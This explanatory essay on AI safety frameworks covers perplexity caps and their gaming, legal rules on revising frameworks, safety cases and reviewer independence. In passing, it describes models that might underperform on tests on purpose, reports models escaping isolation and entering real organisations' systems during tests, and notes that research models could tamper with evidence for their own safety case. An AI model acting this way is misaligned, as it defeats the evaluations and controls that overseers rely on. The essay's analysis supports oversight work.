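In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability scores among open-weight models with the same perplexity rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

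The measure also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If the first divides the passage into 120 tokens, its average loss is 1.0. If the second divides it into 160, its average is 0.75, so it looks better. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would have put Anthropic's models closer to the limit. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was not hard.

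Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke it.

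Larsen and colleagues would adopt the limit anyway, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect it to slow development somewhat, and think the industry could amend it as people found ways around it. They think even an imperfect standard gives people something to add to. They recognise that the limit might crowd out better ones, but think this is probably less important than getting a first standard in place. This is a strong reply to the fear of premature convergence, because it treats the first choice as a draft. It is less persuasive to readers who don't think AI development should slow down immediately, because Larsen and colleagues accept many of the limit's faults for the sake of that delay.

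The critics found the main faults within two weeks by reading the proposal and analysing existing data, without a year's trial. Publishing a draft standard for criticism can therefore provide some of the evidence that supporters of waiting want. It can't show how closely loss tracks dangerous abilities in future models, but developers could find this out by recording both for each new model before agreeing on a binding limit.

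### A method developers already share

Developers may already have converged too early on the basic method of their frameworks. In April 2025, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and argued that all five had similar faults. The three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but they were not writing on its behalf.

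Their central objection is that several of the frameworks treated test results as an upper bound on a model's abilities, when tests give only a lower bound. A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability has at least that much ability, but a model that fails may have the ability without having shown it. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform on purpose. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, gave a related warning that if-then commitments rely on accurate capability evaluations, which were not on track to fill that role.

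Collman and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a minefield. The frameworks do best at avoiding mines that developers can detect, do worse at improving detection, and largely ignore mines that nobody can detect yet. Google DeepMind, for example, defined its thresholds by working out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause a particular harm. But there may be no single minimum set of abilities. A model might help create a dangerous pathogen by having deep practical knowledge of biology, by being very good at learning new skills, or by planning well and delegating the work.

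Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk they are creating, including risks they haven't identified, along with the reliability of their safeguards and the amount of remaining risk they would accept. NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. A guess about unknown dangers could easily give a false impression of precision. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess lets outsiders see and challenge the belief behind a decision to continue, and that a developer can update it later.

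The criticism of OpenAI concerned its 2023 framework, and practice has partly improved since. OpenAI's compliance document describes a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied stricter safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But OpenAI's document gives no figure for the probability of harm the company would accept. Developers also still have to think of a danger before they can write a threshold for it.

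If Collman and colleagues are right, letting developers keep experimenting with thresholds would not solve the problem, because the developers would all be varying the same unsound method. Their critique doesn't support waiting either, since they recommend methods that other industries already use and they believe honest estimates would show that the risk of continuing is unacceptable.

### Whether the variety is an experiment

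Using different frameworks resembles an experiment only if someone can compare the results, and disasters are too rare to allow a useful comparison. Suppose one framework leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves a 10% chance. A developer using the first has a 97% chance of getting through three years safely (0.99³), and a developer using the second has a 73% chance (0.9³). Three safe years would be weak evidence of which framework was better, even though one was ten times as dangerous.

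Smaller failures are more informative, but they are hard to compare because companies build different models and give them different tasks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both entered real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, although the companies' frameworks differed considerably. This suggests that their testing shared a weakness, but it doesn't show which framework would have worked better if both companies had run the same tests.

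Few developers publish enough for outsiders to make such comparisons. Bogen complained to Goldman and Kahn in 2025 that companies were releasing models well before the safety documents they had promised, or without them. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model frontier. Anthropic's Risk Reports are an improvement, despite the redactions. When OpenAI reported how often Astra refused to help with cyberattacks, it compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, not with a competitor's.

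Developers could produce better evidence by reporting a few of the same results while still using different safeguards. They could report how many hours outsiders needed to find a universal jailbreak, or how long a model kept running after monitors detected that it had escaped. OpenAI has given that figure for its September incident, and it would be much more useful alongside equivalent figures from other companies.

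## Who may change a framework, when, and with what disclosure

A complete procedure for revising a safety framework covers how often the developer reviews it, which events bring a review forward, who approves changes, what the developer publishes, and what happens if the developer breaks its own rules. California, the European Union and New York now regulate parts of this procedure, but none requires a developer to get outside permission before loosening its framework.

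### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a company to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year if the company has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

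The Safety and Security chapter of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) has more detailed rules. Developers who sign the code use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can use other suitable methods instead.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is mostly similar to California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York column in the table is based on the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text.

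| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, with enforcement due from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Scheduled review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market | At least once a year |
| What triggers an early review | Criteria the developer chooses | Reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the developer is not following it | Criteria the developer chooses |
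| Disclosure of changes | New text and justification, in public, within 30 days if the change is material | Full text to the AI Office within five business days; a changelog for every update | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general |

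The European fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act and apply to breaches of the Act, not of the code.

SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted, so the developer has to decide whether a change counts. Anthropic's change from "or" to "and" in its weapons threshold, for example, could pass for a minor wording edit. Signatories of the European code must explain every update, however small. But they only have to publish a summary of their framework, and only where necessary, so the public may see less than the AI Office does.

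California doesn't specify what a review must cover, and the developer can keep the result private. An EU signatory must assess whether its framework suits the way it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months. It must also identify any times it failed to follow the framework, explain why, and plan a remedy if the failure could happen again.

The code's examples of reasons for early review include a serious incident or near miss involving the developer's models "or similar models", if it suggests that the developer's own risks are unacceptable. The breach at Hugging Face could therefore have obliged OpenAI's competitors to reassess their frameworks too. In California, a developer only has to describe "any criteria that trigger updates", so it can choose weak ones.

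New York's law is slightly stricter than California's. Both laws require summaries every three months of the risks from models that developers use internally. Under California's law, a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but New York must agree to the change. A new office in New York can also make rules, which might define what counts as a material change. The office has opened registration for large developers, and in November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

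### When a developer breaks its own rules

Under both state laws, the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to comply with its own framework. The penalties are small for companies this large. California's maximum is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers, although a developer could owe more for several violations.

Outsiders can rarely see that a company has ignored its framework, so enforcement depends partly on employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general and do so. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and update them monthly on the investigation.

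The framework is enforceable, including any procedure it sets for making changes. If it requires board approval for every change, a developer that skips this step could face a penalty for breaking its framework. A promise to announce any loosening 60 days in advance would be enforceable in the same way, but neither state requires one. The attorney general cannot penalise a developer for dropping a commitment if it properly removes the commitment from its framework first.

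California's legislators knew they were leaving the content of frameworks to developers. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, supports starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This pace of change is a good reason to keep detailed thresholds out of the law, but a weaker reason to omit a notice period, because 60 days' warning of a change would be just as useful as models become more capable.

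### Who approves changes inside the companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, which is sooner than California requires, and to record the differences in a changelog. But the policy sets no date for its next review and no minimum notice before a change. The changelog entries also vary in detail. Anthropic listed five changes for version 3.4, but for the much larger revision in version 3.0 it wrote only that this was a comprehensive rewrite and linked to an explanation elsewhere.

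The Trust has more power over Risk Reports than over the policy. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because other companies' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small, both the board and the Trust must approve the report, so the Trust could block the decision. But the policy gives the Trust no vote on loosening a threshold, and a looser threshold could let Anthropic proceed without that argument.

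Anthropic also plans to have outsiders check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the board receives a summary of these reports every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, the company's compliance document, and helps decide which updates are necessary. Leaders from several departments, including the heads of preparedness and security, can propose updates. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but the document doesn't require either body's approval.

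OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its compliance document, and its reasons for them, within 30 days, the longest delay California allows. It will assess the document at least every 12 months, considering new capabilities, new safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. These rules do not apply to the Preparedness Framework.

A yearly minimum would not have made Google DeepMind revise its framework any sooner. It matters more for companies that would otherwise leave their frameworks unchanged.

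### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document for regulators as well as a voluntary framework. Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to stay focused on its main measures against the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than grow to cover every legal duty. When OpenAI published its compliance document in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

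The two kinds of document also set different thresholds for harm. SB 53 covers the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's compliance document therefore has to cover much smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does.

A company's compliance document may have to cover risks that its voluntary policy leaves out. Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer covers cyberattacks, but California's definition of catastrophic risk includes some that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so Anthropic's compliance document still has to address those.

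A developer could meet its legal duties and make its voluntary promises in a single document. METR revised its template in November 2025 to cover SB 53 as well as the European code, and marked which passages came from each and which went beyond them. But keeping the documents separate lets a developer set difficult goals without risking a penalty for missing them. Anthropic was not sure it would meet its Roadmap goal for finding jailbreaks. If it had put that goal in its legal framework, its lawyers would have had a good reason to remove it.

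The same freedom makes voluntary promises easier to ignore. OpenAI copied its Critical threshold for cyberattacks almost word for word into the highest tier of its compliance document. But it left out its rule on halting development of Critical models, and made a narrower commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high.

This difference mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. If the rule had been in the compliance document, California's attorney general could have asked a court whether OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI might have had a good defence, but someone outside the company would have judged it.

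Some of SB 53 still applies to voluntary frameworks. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that secretly dropped a voluntary safeguard but kept advertising it could break this rule. The attorney general might also argue that a voluntary framework is part of the legally required one, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title. OpenAI's statement that its two documents "together describe" its practices would support that argument.

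Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legal framework makes less difference when a developer openly changes a promise. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. If that policy had also been its legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, which it did anyway. The separation lets developers promise more but makes the additional promises less dependable, mainly because breaking them is less likely to have legal consequences.

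### A threshold loosened two weeks before a release

Suppose a large developer has a threshold for models that help novices make biological weapons meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. On Monday 1 March 2027, it changes the baseline to currently available tools. Its new model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, so the developer releases it on 15 March without the stricter safeguards. The developer has signed the European code, and the threshold is in its legal framework.

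The table shows what each set of rules would require. The last two rows assume that the developer used Anthropic's procedure or OpenAI's.

| Rules | What the developer must do | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a summary of its risk assessment by 15 March, and the new text and justification by 31 March | Nobody, if it meets these deadlines |
| New York | The same, and have a current registration | Nobody, if it meets these requirements |
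| EU code | Give the AI Office the full text by 8 March, and complete a report justifying the risk before release | The Commission could act, but the developer needs no prior approval |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | Get board approval after consulting the Trust, and publish the text by 1 March | The board, by rejecting the change |
| OpenAI's compliance document | Present the change to the two board bodies, and publish the text and reasons by 31 March | The document gives nobody outside management a veto |

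In California, the public might not learn about the looser threshold until 16 days after the release. The developer must summarise its risk assessment when it releases the model, but it would have carried out that assessment under the new framework. Readers could learn that the model was below the threshold without knowing that the developer had just loosened it. The attorney general could sue over a misleading summary, but not over the change itself.

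New York's registration rule doesn't seem to offer a way to stop the release, because a developer could loosen every threshold in its framework without affecting its registration. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement to lawfully operate a frontier model there, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

The European code comes closest to preventing the release. Signatories must confirm their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, which in this case means by 1 March. The code doesn't make clear whether this deadline also applies to a revised framework, but if it does, a change on 2 March would have been too late.

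The code also requires the developer to justify how its thresholds keep the risk acceptable, with a margin for error, and to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The developer in this example would struggle to justify its thresholds, because changing the comparison did not make the model less dangerous. It could argue that novices can already get similar help elsewhere, so the model adds little risk. But the developer makes this judgement itself, and the AI Office might have only a week to read the new text before the release.

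A week is probably too short for the AI Office to intervene. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting warned that the office's staff were excellent but few, and constantly facing urgent deadlines. They supported expanding the safety unit to 100 people. The Commission could still restrict or recall the model later, but by then someone might already have used it to help make a weapon. If the developer had let people download the weights, a recall could not retrieve every copy.

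Anthropic's procedure would give the public two weeks to object, and the timing would make the change look like a retreat. Anthropic's board would still have to be willing to delay a model nearly ready for sale. Under OpenAI's procedure, the public might not hear about the change until after the release, unless an employee reported it or the company published it early.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would tighten the rules by setting minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Such standards could prevent this release if they included a threshold that the developer could not loosen. Another Senate bill concerns outside verification that developers follow their own frameworks. That would not help here, because the developer rewrote its framework and then followed it. An auditor hired under the White House accord could face the same problem.

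A developer could prevent this kind of change by stating in its legal framework that a looser threshold applies only to models it starts training after publishing the change. It could still correct a mistaken threshold, but it could not use the correction to release a model it had already built. The attorney general could enforce this rule if the developer had to give the same notice before removing it.

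## Standards that fix the goal and leave the method open

Developers and regulators could agree on what a safety framework has to achieve without agreeing on how to achieve it. No developer could then loosen the goal alone, but each could replace tests and safeguards that stopped working. This is the main compromise between people who want a common standard now and people who fear settling on the wrong one. It works only if outsiders can tell whether a developer has reached the goal.

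### Protection against theft, written two ways

A prescriptive standard lists the measures a developer must take. To protect a model's weights, it might require two employees to approve any access to them and limit how much data can leave the company's network each day. An inspector can check compliance with both rules fairly quickly, and a new company knows exactly what to do.

A goal-based standard sets a result that the developer must show it has achieved. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry take this form. For models that could help people with basic training make known types of weapon, Anthropic thinks a developer should "make a strong argument" that theft of the weights would not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require precautions such as central control of software updates, but a developer that found better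 precautions could use those instead.

The prescriptive rule can go out of date. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the rule lets 10 gigabytes leave the network each day. A thief would need at least 100 days to copy the weights out. If the next model's weights take up only 200 gigabytes, a thief could copy them in 20 days, and the developer would still comply. Under the goal-based rule, the developer would have to lower the limit or show that it would catch the thief in time. But the inspector would then have to judge how well the developer detects intruders, which is much harder than checking a network setting.

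A goal can also be too vague to check, which was Stein-Perlman's objection to OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk. A safety case makes the developer's judgement about such a goal explicit enough for others to examine.

### How a safety case works

A safety case must stand up to criticism and covers only a particular use of a system, as defined in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The developer starts with a claim specific enough to be wrong. In the theft example, it might claim that no criminal group will be able to steal the model's weights in the next six months.

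The argument breaks this into smaller claims. Thieves would have to enter the network, reach the weights and copy them out before anyone stopped them. The developer needs to reliably block only one of these steps, so it might focus on the last step and claim that its staff would stop an intruder within 10 days and that copying the weights would take at least 20 days.

Each smaller claim needs evidence. For the 20 days, the developer can cite the file's size and the limit on outgoing data. For the 10 days, it could hire people to attack the network and record how long its staff take to stop them.

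A reviewer who did not write the case then looks for flaws in it, and might ask whether the hired attackers knew how the monitoring worked, whether thieves could compress the file, or whether a cloud provider holds another copy. The developer has to find more evidence, add a safeguard or withdraw the claim. It also has to reopen the case when something in it changes, such as the size of the file.

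Arguments about the model itself are harder. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort them into four categories. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. When that stops being true, the developer can argue that its control measures are strong enough, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues also consider deferring to credible AI advisers.

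Anthropic's recommendations on sabotage by AI follow a similar progression. At first, a developer can base its safety case largely on what its models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need to restrict its models' access, monitor them and show that they do not tend to deceive people.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an argument of this kind. In one of the eight main claims in its section on misaligned models, Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It supports this with four smaller claims, one of them based on experience with its earlier models. In another main claim, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. This shows that the company's confidence depends heavily on the misalignment being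 absent, which would be hard to work out from a list of controls. The section also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent judge of its own safety.

### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

Britain made safety cases a legal requirement for its offshore oil industry after an explosion and fires on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas leaked and ignited.

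Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator, showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards. He also wanted regulations to set goals where possible instead of prescribing equipment and procedures in detail. Britain introduced the safety case requirement in 1992, and an operator could not run an installation unless the regulator had accepted its case.

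Cullen also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production as well as regulating it. The Health and Safety Executive took over. Because Britain changed the regulator and the rules at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much the safety cases themselves improved safety.

A later disaster showed how the method can fail. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fuel reaching a very hot air duct, which is what destroyed the aircraft.

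Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork. They assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open", and the independent adviser supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents that the people operating the equipment could understand and use.

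AI developers could make the same mistake. When Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as evidence that new ones are safe, it reasons partly as the Nimrod's engineers did. It has less justification than they had, because a new model can differ from its predecessor much more than an aircraft changes in a year. Anthropic doesn't rely on this argument alone, but a reviewer should give it little weight whenever a model's abilities have changed a lot.

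### How far developers have moved

Anthropic drew on safety case methods when it wrote version 2.0 of its policy in 2024, and in version 3.0 it based its recommendations to the industry on arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), published the same month as version 2.0, recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Anthropic hopes outside bodies will take over judging its arguments, but until they do, it is largely free to judge them itself.

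OpenAI began applying the method to training after its models had twice escaped isolation. In guidelines published on 28 September 2026, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

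A Chinese news article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The safety case covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

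OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check that the case is true. The company must have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

The dissenting report protects well against the kind of failure that happened with the Nimrod, because it gives someone the job of disagreeing. The vetoes help too, but everyone who holds one works for a company that wants to train the model, whereas an offshore operator needs a regulator to accept its safety case.

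In its policy paper of October 2026, OpenAI similarly proposed that governments start with safeguards that already have broad support, learn from experience and repeatedly strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. It also wanted compatible transparency rules for developers, public institutions able to test models before release, and support for independent assessments. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place."

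This proposal would avoid much of the danger of lock-in, provided that an organization has the authority and staff to keep amending the rules and to remove them when needed. A standard that only became stricter would accumulate requirements like Anthropic's old three-month testing schedule, which took up time without improving the tests.

California's SB 53 already leaves most of the method to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what they say. But California has not set a common level of safety for companies to demonstrate, as a full goal-based standard would.

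### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions, much as Anthropic and METR disagreed over the automated research section of Anthropic's first Risk Report.

Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) raises the more serious objection that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to allow progress. Westover expects reviewers to approve dangerous models and companies to carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Because the arguments would be complicated and hard to standardise, regulators could also favour some companies over others.

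One reply is to make the reviewers independent. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports bar them from having a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so an organisation that depends entirely on work from AI companies would be a poor choice. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, but Anthropic still selects them.

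Letting developers choose their reviewers makes a large difference when reviewers disagree. Suppose a weak safety case has a 30% chance of convincing any given reviewer. If the developer can approach four reviewers separately and use whichever answer it prefers, it has a 76% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.7⁴). If an outside body assigns two reviewers and both must agree, the chance falls to 9% (0.3²). The stricter rule would also block more sound cases, since one that convinces each reviewer 90% of the time would pass only 81% of the time (0.9²). Real reviewers would share some opinions and blind spots, so the second reviewer would add less protection than this calculation suggests.

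Reviewers would disagree less if they had shared standards of evidence. For example, a standard could let a developer claim to detect intruders within 10 days only if it has tested this against attackers who know how its monitoring works. Reviewers could still disagree about whether 10 days is fast enough, but they would be judging the same kind of evidence. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise these standards so that they don't compete by accepting weaker arguments.

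A standard can also combine the goal with a short list of minimum controls. A developer would have to limit access to the weights and keep logs that nobody can alter, however persuasive its safety case. Inspectors could check these controls without judging the whole safety case. The list would eventually go out of date, so a developer should be able to replace a control after showing reviewers that the new one works at least as well.

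These replies make a bad approval less likely, but they don't supply a good argument where none exists. In that case the reviewer should reject the safety case, and needs the power to make the developer stop. Westover doubts this would happen in practice and prefers cruder limits that start immediately. For example, companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or use less computing power for that research.

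Such limits are prescriptive, and officials could apply them without understanding a model's inner workings. They would also reduce dangers that arise before release, such as a foreign government stealing a company's research. OpenAI's guidelines cover some of that period because they apply to training, but they do not slow research that has passed review. But a general limit would delay harmless work as well as dangerous work, and Westover recognises that pausing for too long could let an adversary get ahead. The choice between general limits and review depends largely on how much people trust reviewers to refuse approval.

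### Which parts to fix now

A standard can fix some parts of a framework early and leave others open. It makes sense to fix a part early if people understand it well or would learn little by waiting. It also helps to settle early the parts that are hard to change later, as long as the first choice is likely to be reasonable.

| Part | How well people understand it | Cost of changing it later | What to fix now |
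|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Fairly well | High, because old and new records stop matching | The main terms |
| Incident reporting | Well, from other industries | Low, but nobody can recover reports that companies never made | Who reports, to whom and how soon |
| Risk limits | Severity fairly well, probability poorly | High if companies have planned around the limit | The severity of harm, and a provisional limit on its probability |
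| Capability thresholds | Biology fairly well, automated research poorly | Moderate, because developers have to reassess their models | The threshold for biology |
| Tests | Poorly, and they can become outdated within months | Low if developers run the old and new tests together for a while | What a test has to show |
| Safeguards | Ordinary security well, control of advanced models poorly | Low for settings, high for buildings and hardware | The result, and some minimum controls |

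Companies and governments still define basic terms differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, while SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A regulator comparing companies' reports needs one definition. Agreeing on one takes little new research, but it can leave something out, as the first version of Anthropic's policy did by covering only catastrophes that a single model directly caused. A shared definition therefore needs a procedure for adding cases.

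Incident reports also help people decide everything else in the table. Lehane wants companies to notify an organisation promptly in writing when a model has breached its security and accessed, altered or destroyed protected material. OpenAI was still working out which other incidents the rules should cover. Starting with a fairly broad rule would be better, because officials can't learn from incidents they never hear about. The rule could be narrowed if they receive too many trivial reports, which they can ignore in the meantime.

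The acceptable level of risk is mainly a question of values, so another year of testing would not settle it. Developers also can't settle it separately, because their risks add up. If six companies each accept a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the public faces an annual chance of almost 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). Governments are better placed to limit the total risk, since the public bears it. Nobody can yet measure such a probability accurately, so at first the limit's main use would be to make developers state and defend their estimates.

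Among capability thresholds, the one for biology is closest to ready for standardization, except that its baseline is unsettled. That baseline could follow Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which compares what a team could do with the new system to what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for automated research is a much worse candidate, because Anthropic has kept rewording it and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

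It would be a mistake for a standard to lock in particular tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff began using a model trained for very long tasks and saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. If a standard had named the old tests, the model could have met the standard and still behaved badly.

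A standard can instead specify how thorough the testing must be. Anthropic's early policy gave testers 1% of the computing power used for training to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic later found that specific methods can become outdated, so it required testers to match the effort it would expect from an attacker. The newer rule is harder to check but still serves its purpose when methods improve.

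The minimum controls for safeguards can come from ordinary computer security, where restricting access and keeping logs are long-established practices. Much less is known about controlling models that do most of a company's research. Anthropic warns that such models might carry out much of the analysis behind their own safety case and be able to tamper with the evidence. Until developers can rule that out, meeting the minimum controls should not count as showing that such a model is safe.
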